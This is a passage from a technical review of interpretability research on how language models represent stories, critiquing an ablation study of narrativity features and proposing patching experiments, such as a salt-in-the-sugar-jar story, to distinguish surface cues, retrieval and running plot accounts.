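- **Event sequencing:** how clearly the passage presents events that follow one another.
- **World building:** how well a reader can picture and inhabit the world of the passage.

A passage's narrativity is the mean of its three ratings. A passage in which Gabriel hides beside a church and watches a woman shop for food scored 5.0, while a philosophical passage about what it means to understand something scored 1.2. Most passages averaged below 2 or above 4, so the ratings mainly separate two kinds of text.

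Liu and colleagues had language models rate the remaining 13,530 passages and used those ratings to choose components. They kept the students' ratings for testing.

### Choosing components and switching them off

The researchers looked at attention heads, neurons (single units in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time) and sparse autoencoder features. For each passage, they averaged each component's activity over all tokens. They kept every component whose average had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. In Llama, this left 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features, or about 0.1% of all its features.

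To ablate heads and neurons, they set their outputs to zero. To ablate a set S of features, they subtracted the features' contributions from each hidden state x:

x_ablated = x − Σ zⱼdⱼ, summing over every feature j in S,

where zⱼ is the feature's activity at that token and dⱼ is its direction.

They then measured how much worse each model became at predicting the 394 passages that the students had rated. The table shows the correlation between this extra prediction loss and narrativity, with the number of ablated components in brackets.

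| Components removed | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | −0.01 (2) | 0.13 (3) | 0.27 (28) |
| Neurons | 0.84 (2,534) | 0.65 (3,470) | 0.65 (4,157) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.83 (695) | 0.86 (2,529) | 0.84 (1,211) |

As a baseline, the researchers removed ten random sets with the same number and type of components and averaged the results. The correlations were all between −0.06 and 0.07.

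The high correlations for features are weaker evidence than they seem, because they largely follow from how the researchers chose the features. When a feature is inactive, zⱼ is zero, so subtracting the feature's contribution changes nothing. The chosen features are most active on storylike passages, so removing them changes the hidden states most on those passages, and almost any large change to hidden states makes predictions worse. A correlation also doesn't measure how much worse the predictions get. The text the models write is more informative.

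### Stories that turn into explanations

Liu and colleagues wrote 900 prompts on 90 topics. Half asked for a story ("Write a story about a teacher") and half for an explanation of the same topic. They left out GPT-2 because it couldn't reliably produce coherent text. Two other language models rated the outputs.

Removing the chosen features lowered the scores of Gemma's texts by 1.3 to 1.9 points on the three five-point scales, and those of Llama's texts by 1.0 to 1.5. Removing random sets of features lowered Gemma's scores by about 0.4 points and Llama's by about 0.1. Removing neurons had a smaller effect than removing features, and removing heads had very little effect. These averages include the explanations, which had less narrativity to lose, so the stories' scores must have fallen by more than the averages.

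Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories. Llama wrote one story in each pair with the chosen features removed and the other with a random set of features removed, and the researchers did not know which was which. In 78 pairs, a majority judged the story written with random features removed to be more storylike.

Some of the altered outputs were failures, such as "I don't know what to write about a disappearance." To check whether these explained the result, the researchers dropped every prompt for which any version of the model gave a very short or repetitive answer. Only 166 of Llama's 900 prompts remained, but its texts still lost 0.9 to 1.4 points on them, and random ablation still had almost no effect. Such failures therefore don't explain the loss of narrativity, at least in the remaining texts.

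### Repairing a bicycle

The researchers then sorted the features into three groups, by the rating each feature's activity correlated with most strongly, and removed one group at a time. The table summarises Llama's responses to "Write a story concerning repairing a bicycle", with their scores for agency, event sequencing and world building.

| Features removed | Llama's text | Agency | Events | World |
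|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A cyclist swerves, hits a pothole and falls off. | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Agency | Repairing a bicycle takes patience, and the first step is to identify the problem. | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Event sequencing | John has a flat tyre. He wants to ride to the park but can't. | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| World building | A cyclist gets a flat tyre, then rides home very happy. | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Without the agency features, Llama wrote the opening of a repair manual. Without the event features, it still produced a character, John, with a goal and an obstacle, but nothing happened to him. This example comes closest to suggesting that some features are involved in plot, because an event is a change of state and John's state doesn't change.

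Other examples are less clear. In one chosen at random, about competition for water, removing the event features lowered the event score only from 4.5 to 4, and Llama still wrote about a thirsty man searching a desert. Removing the agency features again produced an essay, about water as a precious resource.

The next table gives the average change across all the story prompts.

| Features removed | Gemma: agency | Gemma: events | Gemma: world | Llama: agency | Llama: events | Llama: world |
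|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Event sequencing | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World building | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

In both models, removing the agency features harmed event sequencing more than removing the event features did. The number of features removed can't explain this in Llama, which had 416 agency features and 414 event features. Removing the world-building features didn't harm world building the most.

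Liu and colleagues tentatively conclude that the models represent narrative in a strongly agent-centred way. A simpler interpretation is that, without the agency features, the models write explanations instead of stories, and explanations score low on everything. Subtracting the losses in the table from Llama's normal story scores gives about 1.7 for agency, 1.3 for events and 1.7 for world building. Its ordinary explanations score 1.8, 1.5 and 2.0. The event score may therefore have fallen because the text was no longer a story, rather than because the model needs agents to put events in sequence.

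The three groups also overlap in what they respond to. While the models were writing, each group's activity correlated at least 0.70 with all three ratings.

### What the random sets rule out

The random baseline shows that removing 1,211 features at random doesn't make Llama stop writing stories. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match the random sets to the chosen ones by layer or size of contribution, and such matching matters a lot for sparse autoencoder features.

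In Gemma, only about 100 of the 16,000 features at each layer are active at any given token, so a random set of 2,529 features would contain only about 15 active ones across all 26 layers. The chosen features are probably active much more often, since a feature that is rarely active is unlikely to correlate strongly with ratings across thousands of passages. In Llama, random ablation changed the ratings so little that the annotators were in effect comparing the altered model with a nearly normal one. Their 78 votes show that the intervention made the stories less storylike, but they don't rule out that other interventions of the same strength would do the same.

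A fairer baseline would be a set of features that are just as active on stories but were chosen for another reason, such as a response to quotation marks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows why this could change the conclusion. The study identified the attention heads and larger processing blocks that matter for each of six tasks, including addition and science questions. For most tasks, removing these components hurt performance more than removing a random set matched in number and type. But removing the components for a different task hurt performance nearly as much. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of selecting components and 5.4 points with another. Sets of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but preliminary tests on learned features similar to those in Liu and colleagues' study were less encouraging.

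Setting a component to zero can also cause general damage. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value that can push a model well outside its normal range. Replacing a component's output with its average over many texts does less damage, because it removes what varies between texts and keeps what is constant, such as generic grammatical processing. Liu and colleagues leave this method to future work.

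The choice between zeros and averages may not matter much in Llama. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five of Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads did about as much damage as setting them to averages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on individual units, and the drops in performance they caused correlated at about 0.99 in Llama, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. Zero is also a less arbitrary value for sparse autoencoder features, because inactive features normally output zero. But subtracting more than a thousand features at once may produce hidden states that no real text would produce.

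### Can the features be taken at face value?

The feature labels are automatically generated descriptions from the website Neuronpedia. Many fit the theory. For example, a Llama feature labelled "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences" correlates most with agency, and a GPT-2 feature for physical spaces correlates most with world building. A classifier given only the labels predicted a feature's group with F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.58, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

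But many labels describe punctuation. Besides the Gemma feature mentioned at the start, Llama has a punctuation feature whose activity correlates with narrativity at 0.81. In Gemma, the agency group includes a feature labelled "punctuation marks and sentence endings", the event group includes "end punctuation in sentences", and the world-building group includes "punctuation and sentence-ending cues". Features with such similar labels are very unlikely to represent three different parts of a story. However, the labels could be wrong, and a feature that is active at full stops might carry information about the sentence that just ended, as other hidden states at full stops do.

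Sparse autoencoders may also fail to find the features a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features and tested whether four types of autoencoder could find them. In the more realistic version of the test, one type found 43% of the features. The other three found only 7% to 9%, although they reproduced the hidden states fairly well.

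The researchers then trained autoencoders on real models, including Gemma-2-2B, but kept some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. On standard tests, these versions scored nearly the same as normal autoencoders: 0.87 versus 0.90 for how interpretable their features were, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing the model's output. A feature can therefore have a sensible label and a causal effect without being a unit that the model uses.

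Sparse autoencoders can still be useful. *Steering LLMs?*, whose full title states that they can outperform simple baselines, treats them as sets of linear probes without known labels. On that view, Liu and colleagues found a large set of probes that respond to storylike text. They removed the whole set at once, so their overall result doesn't depend on whether each probe matches a natural unit, though their division into agency, events and world building does.

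### Answering questions about stories

If the chosen features help a model follow a plot, removing them should make it worse at answering questions about stories. On a multilingual version of the Story Cloze Test, Gemma's accuracy in English fell by 11.6 points from 82.7%, and Llama's fell by 7.1 points from 85.0%. These losses were 9.1 and 6.4 points larger than under random ablation. On OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, both models lost only about half a point, no more than random ablation could explain.

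This appears to be the expected pattern, but the two tests differ in format as well as subject. In the story test, the model's answer is the ending to which it assigns the higher probability per word. Damaging its ability to predict storylike prose will therefore lower its score, even if it follows the events as well as before. The endings also contain stylistic cues. In the science test, the model only has to predict the letter of the right option.

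CosmosQA is a better comparison because it also uses answer letters but asks about the causes and effects of events in personal blogs. Llama's accuracy fell only 2.0 points from 81.2%, 1.6 points more than under random ablation. Gemma lost 2.8 points more than under random ablation, but its accuracy was only 42.6% before ablation, and guessing would give 25%. Without these features, Llama lost much of its ability to write a story but remained almost as good at working out why events in one had happened. Some of the questions may be answerable from cues alone, but Llama's small loss is still hard to reconcile with the claim that these features represent the plot.

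The translated stories support the same conclusion. The events are the same in every language, so features that represent them should matter in every language. In Gemma, ablating the chosen features did more damage than random ablation in Russian, Chinese and Hindi as well as English. In Llama, this was true only in English, which suggests many of Llama's chosen features respond to English wording.

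Liu and colleagues also tested whether models make things up by using their storytelling ability to fill gaps in their knowledge. If so, removing the features should make a model less likely to prefer false statements. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, removing them raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points more than random ablation did. But accuracy fell on a test of faithfulness in dialogue and barely changed on a third test.

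### Genre or plot?

The study is good evidence that these models use internal information about whether a text is a story, but not that they represent the plot of a particular story. The ratings that guided the search contain no information about who did what, so they would be the same if Mary's ball were in the attic instead.

Most of the correlation also comes from differences between genres. The researchers chose features whose activity correlated with narrativity at 0.5 or more across all the passages. When they compared passages only with others from the same genre, the typical correlation fell to between 0.27 and 0.29. It was close to zero for legal texts (0.04 to 0.06) and only about 0.2 for fables, partly because narrativity varies little within each of these genres. For history books, where some passages recount events and others analyse them, it reached 0.45 in Llama. So the features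 respond to something finer than a text's genre, most likely whether the individual passage tells a story.

A model can identify narrative passages from simple cues. A classifier that Piper and Bagga trained only on parts of speech distinguished narrative from non-narrative passages with an F1 score of 0.87. Its input didn't include the words themselves, so it couldn't have relied on what happened in a passage. Liu and colleagues don't report how much of their features' activity these grammatical patterns could explain.

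Other researchers have found the same kind of information by probing. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activity of Mistral-7B to distinguish narrative, explanation, instructions, speech and code. Their best F1 score was 0.98 on generated texts and 0.71 on web pages, which had different and less distinct categories. The classifiers did worse on a copy of the model with random weights, so the model's training had made the text types easier to detect.

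To find features for informal language in Gemma-2-9B, *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compared the same ambiguous word in its slang and literal senses, looking only at the tokens of that word. A similar method could reduce the problem of surface cues in a study of narrative, which could compare a word such as "opened" in a story and in an instruction manual.

Steering how a story sounds doesn't give control over what happens in it. An audiovisual installation described in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers a language model so that its text moves from calm to hurricane and back, following Joseph Conrad's novella. The steering produces the arc, but the text sometimes becomes incoherent or misrepresents how the characters relate to one another. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) steers a model with a direction computed from 50 pairs of creative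 and standard prompts for short stories. *Creative Collision* (2026) combines directions for the personas of two film directors. Both target a manner of writing, as Liu and colleagues' features seem to.

### What narratologists could learn

Liu and colleagues suggest that narratologists could study language models as "narrative models". Narratologists have traditionally started from a hypothetical model of narrative and checked it against individual works. A language model instead learns from a huge number of examples which features of stories tend to occur together. Researchers can then remove parts of what it has learned and observe the effect on its writing, which they can't do with a human novelist.

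The apparent priority of agents is the most interesting result for narratology, but it needs better evidence because it may reflect the passages more than the models. In this collection, the texts without characters are mostly contracts, court decisions and academic writing, which also lack scenes and sequences of events. Texts that have some of the three dimensions but not others would be more informative. A recipe has a clear sequence but no particular agent, and a character sketch has an agent but few events. If removing the agency features left recipes intact but disrupted the sequence of events in stories, that would support the agent-centred account.

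Researchers could also use the method to compare theories. The handbook entry *Narrativity* describes Meir Sternberg's view that narrativity comes from suspense, curiosity and surprise, which depend on the gap between when events happen and when the text reveals them. The ratings in Liu and colleagues' study hardly cover these qualities. *ARGUS* (2026) has human annotators rate argumentative texts both on Sternberg's three qualities and on agency, event sequencing and world building, so similar ratings of stories would allow a direct comparison. Repeating the search with Sternberg's qualities might identify quite different features. Steg, Slot and Pianzola (2022), in *Computational Detection of Narrativity*, found that the results of computer models of narrativity depend on the definition researchers choose.

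The handbook also describes a distinction from Marie-Laure Ryan that is closer to the question of plot. A text can tell a well-formed story but have low narrativity in its telling, because descriptions and digressions slow the action. A single score combines the two. With separate ratings, researchers could test whether different components respond to well-formed stories and to brisk narration. Components that respond to how well a story is structured might still not distinguish one plot from another, so researchers would need to test that too.

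## Experiments that could tell a represented plot from surface cues

A model that correctly places Mary's ball in the garden could have reached that answer in at least three ways. The cue hypothesis is that it relies only on regularities of wording, style and genre, for example by choosing the place the text mentions last. The retrieval hypothesis is that it stores each fact at the words that state it, and combines facts only when a question or the next word of the story depends on them. The running-account hypothesis is that it keeps a record of the whole story and updates it after every sentence, even if nothing depends on the record yet.

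So far, experiments with boxes favour retrieval over a running account of their contents. Tang and colleagues found little sign of such an account, and *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* reports a similar result for boxes that exchange their contents. Information about the exchange passes through the tokens between the exchange and the answer, and the model applies it when it answers. A model with an updated record would only have to read off which object is now in the box.

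A task about boxes has no plot, though, and different hypotheses could be right about different facts. For example, a model might keep track of who is in the scene, look up the colour of somebody's coat when asked, and predict the ending from the genre.

### The same events in other words

Two texts can have the same words and different events:

- Tom left for the shop. Then Mary carried the ball to the garden.
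- Mary carried the ball to the garden. Then Tom left for the shop.

In the second text, but not the first, Tom is at home when Mary moves the ball. A flashback, by contrast, can change the words and the order of telling while keeping the events the same. For example, "The ball was in the garden. Mary had taken it there once Tom was out" describes the same move as the first text.

A model that uses only surface cues should give the same answers for the two texts that share the same words. Under the other two hypotheses, the model's answers should follow the events. To test whether the model retrieves facts on demand or keeps a running account, a researcher could end every text with "It began to rain" and patch the hidden states of that sentence from one text into another. A running account would be in those states, so a patch from the second text into the first should change the answer about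 whether Tom was at home, while a patch from the flashback should change nothing. If the model retrieves facts on demand, neither patch should change the answer, because the sentence about rain has nothing to do with the ball.

Flashbacks are useful here because they are rare. *Go Back in Time* (2022) reports that ordinary language models put more than 80% of neighbouring events in chronological order when they write stories, so a model that assumes the first event mentioned came first will usually be right. However, the chronological and flashback versions of a story are not equally predictable. Someone who loses consciousness may well wake up in hospital, but people end up in hospital for many other reasons. Even a perfect reader would therefore find one version more surprising than the other, so the experiment should compare the model's answers rather than its perplexity.

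The same idea extends to whole plots. In an example from Hatzel and colleagues, Anna loses her purse and Dan returns it. Annotators must choose which of two stories is more similar: Brian loses a backpack and finds it himself, or Alex loses a ring while swimming and Karen later returns it. The intended answer is the ring story. Shared words help little on this task (56% accuracy, against 50% for guessing), but genre may help. Systems whose embeddings did better on story similarity also tended to group stories by genre better (correlation 0.67). The wrong option should therefore come from the same genre as the right one.

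*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used stories that illustrate the same proverb in different settings. Probes on small Llama models scored about 0.35 out of 1 at ranking candidate stories. The models scored about the same when asked directly, and they placed a matching story above a non-matching one in only 45% to 49% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. So the probes probably found very little. The closed models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.82, which shows that the task is possible. On a second task, about parallel phrases in Latin sermons, the probes scored 0.93, lower than the 0.98 scored by a baseline that used only the distance between the phrases.

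### Consequences far from their cause

Suppose the first page of a story says Mary can't swim, and fifty sentences later she falls into a pond. A second version says she swims well and is otherwise identical up to the fall. *PASTA* (2022) includes a task that is a useful model for writing such pairs. The task is to revise a story as little as possible so that a reader can infer a fact the story never states.

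If the model uses only surface cues, the pond scene should continue much the same in both versions. If it retrieves earlier facts only when they matter, its hidden states should hardly differ while Mary eats breakfast, then diverge when she nears the water. If it keeps a running account of the plot, they should differ during breakfast too. Human readers surely don't keep every fact about a character in mind all the time, so the strictest form of this prediction probably fails for people too. Testing facts that bear on the current scene would be fairer.

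The pond story can also test whether a model represents how facts depend on one another. Whether Mary panics, whether Tom jumps in and whether she needs rescuing all depend on whether she can swim. If the model keeps a running account of the story, a single edit to that fact before the fall should change all three but not the weather. By contrast, Steele and colleagues found that an edit in one small model changed an object's colour but not who received the object, even though that depended on its colour.

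### Wrong answers

All three hypotheses allow correct answers, so mistakes can be more informative. Suppose a model says the ball is in the kitchen when it is actually in the garden. A researcher could train a probe on stories for which the model answers correctly, then apply it to this story before the model reads the question.

If a model that keeps a running account of the story wrongly answers "kitchen", the account should already be wrong, and the probe should also output "kitchen". If the model instead retrieves separate records, those may be correct (Mary has the ball, Mary is in the garden), with the error appearing only when it combines them. A model that relies on a surface cue should answer wrongly wherever the cue is misleading. The probe could be relying on the same cue, so some of the stories need errors that no obvious cue explains. If the model does keep a running account,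 replacing the faulty state with a correct one should then fix the answer.

If the model tracks the plot, its mistakes should also agree with each other. Suppose it gets the ball's location wrong in 10% of stories, and the room Mary must enter to fetch it wrong in 10%. If the errors are independent, both answers will be wrong in about 1% of stories. If both errors come from the same faulty record, that figure could be as high as 10%, and both answers would name the same wrong room. Errors can also coincide because some stories are harder than others, so the comparison should use many rewordings of the same story.

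McGovern and colleagues come closest to this design, but they compare the average scores of probes and answers, which can be the same even when the probes and answers are wrong about different stories.

### New genres and languages

A probe trained on short English stories may have learned how such stories are worded. The obvious test is to apply it, without further training, to a detective story, to the household log about Mary's ball, and to a story in Hindi with different names. If the probe detects only surface cues, its accuracy should fall to that of a predictor that uses the text alone. The retrieval and running-account hypotheses both predict some transfer, so this test can provide evidence against the surface-cue hypothesis but can't distinguish between the other two.

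A probe's failure to transfer between sets of stories is harder to interpret. Prakash and colleagues found what looked like the same procedure in two collections of stories, but the model encoded its labels along different directions in each. Patching may be more informative than probing. Suppose hidden states from an English story in which the ball goes to the attic make the model answer a question about a Hindi story with the Hindi word for "attic". The patched information then can't be specific to English wording. Patching only a neutral sentence, such as the one about the rain, would again help distinguish retrieval from a running account of the story.

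### Rival theories of narrative

Theories of narrative disagree about which changes to a story matter. The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp described fairy tales as sequences of functions, such as a villain doing harm and a hero putting it right. Moving a scene from the kitchen to the garden doesn't change those functions, but it does change the place, which situation-model theorists say is one of five things readers use to keep track of events. Having a thief return a stolen ball instead of keeping it changes the functions, even if the place stays the same.

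A researcher could make both kinds of edit to the same stories, changing the same number of words each time, and compare their effects on one model. If the model relies on surface cues, the change in wording should predict the effects at least as well as either theory does. If the model retrieves earlier text when it needs it, each edit should matter only at sentences that depend on the edited text. If the model keeps a running account of the plot, the effects of an edit should persist through unrelated sentences, and the better theory would be the one that treats the edits with lasting effects as important.

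The only such result so far concerns text rather than hidden states. Hatzel and colleagues report that one team reached at most 63% accuracy when it judged story similarity by Propp's functions, while its best system reached 78%. The team concluded that the functions suit these plot summaries badly. That may be true, but Propp devised the functions for Russian fairy tales, and the summaries cover many kinds of stories.

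### Hearing a story twice

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with people, since changing a story's wording changes brain activity regardless of how the listener understands the plot. Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn (2026), in *Narrative “twist” shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features*, avoided this problem by playing the same recording twice. They scanned 36 adults during an 18-minute podcast drama in which Steve, a bad-tempered man, shops for a dress and Lucy, a pushy assistant, serves him. Halfway through, listeners learn that Steve is trying to survive an apocalypse and that Lucy is a robot working against him. Lucy's early remark that Steve is skinny sounds like small talk on the first listen and like evidence of hardship on the second.

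For each brain region and each moment of the story, the researchers computed

shift = 1 − r,

where r is the correlation between the region's activity patterns in the two hearings. Familiarity could also change brain activity, so they compared the part before the twist, which people interpret differently the second time, with the part after it, which they interpret the same way both times.

The shift was larger before the twist. The average difference was only about 0.01, but was much clearer in some regions, including the left hippocampus and the precuneus, which earlier work links to combining information over long periods. The primary auditory cortex showed no significant difference, as expected, since the sound was the same. The researchers also picked five early episodes that most listeners said they had reinterpreted. These shifted more than five matched episodes from the same part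 of the story, mainly in the temporal lobes. The regions that responded to reinterpreted episodes overlapped little with those that responded to the change in the overall situation.

This is good evidence that the activity depends on interpretation and not only on sound, but it comes from a single story, and listeners always start without knowing the twist. To test whether time alone would produce the pattern, Sava-Segal and colleagues checked recordings of people who heard an ordinary story twice, and found little sign that it would. They suggest adding a group that learns the twist before the first hearing. They also could not alter the activity to see what changed, so the study can't show that listeners use it to follow the plot.

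Both gaps are easy to fill with a language model. The model retains nothing between runs unless someone supplies the earlier text, so a researcher can run it on the same sentences after a preface that reveals the twist or after an irrelevant one, and can then intervene on the model. Isolating the effect of revealing the twist is harder, because every hidden state in the story can draw on the preface, and any change to the preface will have some effect on those states. The two prefaces should therefore differ as little as possible.

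### Salt in the sugar jar

Here is a story that meets this requirement.

1. Mary kept sugar in a jar and in a tin.
2. One night, her brother secretly filled the jar with salt and the tin with sugar.
3. In the morning, Mary baked Tom a cake with two cups from the jar.
4. She swept the floor.
5. Tom arrived at four and hung his coat in the hall.
6. Mary cut him a large slice.

The irrelevant version swaps "jar" and "tin" in sentence two, so the salt goes into the tin, which Mary doesn't use. The two prefaces contain the same words, and everything after them is identical, but the cake is salty only in the first version. In half of the stories Mary should bake from the tin, so that neither container predicts the answer. Some stories should say that her brother filled "the jar, but not the tin, with salt", which puts "tin" closer to "salt", so that picking the nearest container gives the wrong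 answer.

The researcher asks four questions, each in a separate run: what Mary put in the cake, how Tom reacts to his first bite, what Mary thinks she put in, and where Tom's coat is. The preface should change only the first two answers, because Mary thinks she used sugar in both versions and the coat is always in the hall.

Next come the hidden states. Let d be the distance between the hidden states for the same sentence after the two prefaces. Some distance will arise simply because the prefaces differ. To estimate how much, the researcher writes another pair of stories in which Mary buys the cake, so that the salt never matters, and computes

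D = d(home-made cake) − d(bought cake).

If D is clearly above zero at a sentence, the model's processing of that sentence probably depends on whether the cake is salty. The sentences about the floor and the coat correspond to the matched episodes in the brain study, and the sentence about the slice corresponds to a reinterpreted one.

The intervention uses two patches. One copies the hidden states of sentences four and five, at every layer, from the salty story into the sweet one. The other copies those of the first three sentences and holds sentences four and five as they were in the sweet story. In both cases the model then processes the slice and the question afresh. As in the beaker experiment by Li and colleagues, the words at sentences four and five are the same in both runs, so they can't carry the difference themselves. The effect of a patch is

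T = (L_patched − L_sweet) / (L_salty − L_sweet),

where L is the logarithm of the odds of "salt" against "sugar". T is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it makes the sweet story's answer as salty as the other's.

| Measurement | Surface cues | Retrieval | Running account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the cake | Follows the wording | Salt only in the salty story | Salt only in the salty story |
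| Tom's reaction | Follows the wording or genre | Fits the cake | Fits the cake |
| What Mary thinks | Follows the wording | Sugar | Sugar |
| D at the floor and the coat | Near 0 | Near 0 | Above 0 |
| D at the slice | Near 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| T, patching the floor and the coat | No consistent effect | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| T, patching the first three sentences | No consistent effect | Near 1 | Near 0 |

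If a model's answers hardly differ between the two stories, T has almost nothing in its denominator and should be left out.

Patches need their own controls. Patching between the two bought-cake stories should not change any answer. Patching in the middle sentences from an unrelated story shows how much patching disrupts the model's answers in general. In the main experiment, the answers about the coat and Mary's belief should stay the same, because a patch that makes the model answer "salt" to every question has not transferred a plot.

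In a further variation, the brother uses salt in the story that supplies the hidden states and chalk in the story that receives them. In the receiving story, the chalk is in the tin and the cake is sweet. If the patched states record the substance, the model should answer "salt". If they record only that the cake contains whatever the brother hid, it should answer "chalk", as Llama answered "beer" in the restaurant experiments. The patch can't have copied "chalk" from the supplying story, where the brother uses salt.

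Intermediate values are quite likely. A model might keep a partial record and also use the earlier text, so that both patches have some effect. It might also keep a running account but rely on the original text when the two conflict, which would look like retrieval. To check, the researcher could prevent the model from using the first three sentences when it processes the last sentence and the question. A model with a running account should still answer that the cake is salty.

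One story would prove little, so the experiment needs a few hundred, with different twists (a stopped clock, letters in the wrong envelopes). The stories also need middles of different lengths, because a record that lasts for two sentences may be lost over two hundred.

### How the methods can mislead

The patches in the salt experiment replace whole hidden states, which is crude but safe in one respect. To find the part of a hidden state that holds a particular fact, researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. They then test a proposed algorithm by patching only some of those coordinates and converting the result back into a hidden state.

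Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the method can align almost any network with any algorithm. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
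- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every text has its own hidden state, an unrestricted map can in effect identify the text, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and output a hidden state that makes the network produce that answer. This is the same problem as with a powerful decoder, except that the map also controls the network's output.

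This has also happened in an experiment with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Nonlinear maps perfectly aligned an algorithm for this task with untrained networks that had random weights, but the maps failed on names that were not in their training data. Testing on new names, and preferably new plots, is therefore a practical safeguard, although the proof does not cover how well a map will generalise.

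Linear maps were better evidence because their success rose with the model's ability to do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly. Using only linear maps may therefore miss little.

It doesn't remove the problem, though. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map to make a model's verb depend on the subject's gender, with "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". No competent model follows such a rule. The map joined a direction that separates men from women to another that controls the verb. In a story, a map could similarly join a direction that distinguishes "jar" from "tin" to one that makes "salt" more likely, and the result would look like knowledge of the cake.

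Removing the directions that a map has found helps test whether the model uses them. The researchers had also found a linear map for carrying the one in two-digit addition. When they deleted its two dimensions from Llama 3.1 8B, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%, so it evidently didn't need them. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions to add.

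Interventions based on probes have a further weakness. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how completely such an intervention changes its target and how far it leaves other properties alone, which they call selectivity. Their overall score for reliability is

R = 2CS / (C + S),

where C is completeness and S is selectivity. They tested six methods on BERT, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. The target was whether the subject is singular or plural, and the property to leave alone was the number of another noun nearby. The table gives four of the methods at BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable setting.

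| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the value, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the value, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear methods worked best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep worked best in the last three. Removing information worked worst, perhaps because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the edited state is unlike anything the model normally processes. This is a problem for Harding's test of use, which relies on removing information. Replacing the information with an alternative is a safer experiment.

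The study covers one old model and two simple properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama 3 8B and reports a newer method with perfect completeness, but its tests are also about grammar. Changing one fact in a story can require changing others, a problem that grammar mostly avoids. If the cake becomes salty, Tom's reaction should change too, so an edit that is perfectly selective in Canby and colleagues' sense would break the plot. An experimenter has to decide beforehand which facts should change as a result of the edit and which should stay the same.

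### When readers disagree

The salt experiment covers only questions that nearly every reader would answer the same way. Readers agree less about much of what interests people in stories. In Hatzel and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators disagreed about 406 of 1,237 story comparisons. Their agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked which aspects had influenced their choice, they agreed barely more than chance about theme (0.05) and course of action (0.07), and only slightly more about outcome (0.11).

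These figures exaggerate the problem, since the researchers kept only comparisons on which two language models disagreed. Even so, they estimated that one annotator's choice would match an ideal label about 78% of the time, and that the final labels would be at most 89% accurate. A probe that scored 80% against such labels might be missing something about the stories, or it might be right where the labels are wrong. Disputed labels also make rival theories hard to compare, because the theory with vaguer categories will tend to score lower regardless of what the model represents.

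One remedy is to have the model predict how readers divide instead of a single correct answer. If 60% of readers think Mary forgave her brother, a model that gives that reading a probability of 0.6 has captured the disagreement that a majority label leaves out. This still wouldn't show whether the model has a single, uncertain account of Mary or has only learned how people tend to talk about siblings.

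### What depends on the definition of understanding

Even perfect data would not settle the whole dispute, because a test doesn't define what its results are evidence of. In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) compare understanding to colour. On one philosophical view, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, they propose that a system understands language, under stated conditions, if its test results would make an average observer confident enough that it does. The people who set the test's aims choose the conditions and decide how much confidence is enough.

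This makes understanding depend rather heavily on the observer, who may be easy to fool if average. But it does describe how researchers can accept the same result and disagree about what it shows. On Bender and Koller's definition, even a flawless running account would leave open whether the model understands. Harding requires that a representation can be wrong and Yetman doesn't, and patching experiments can't settle which definition to adopt.

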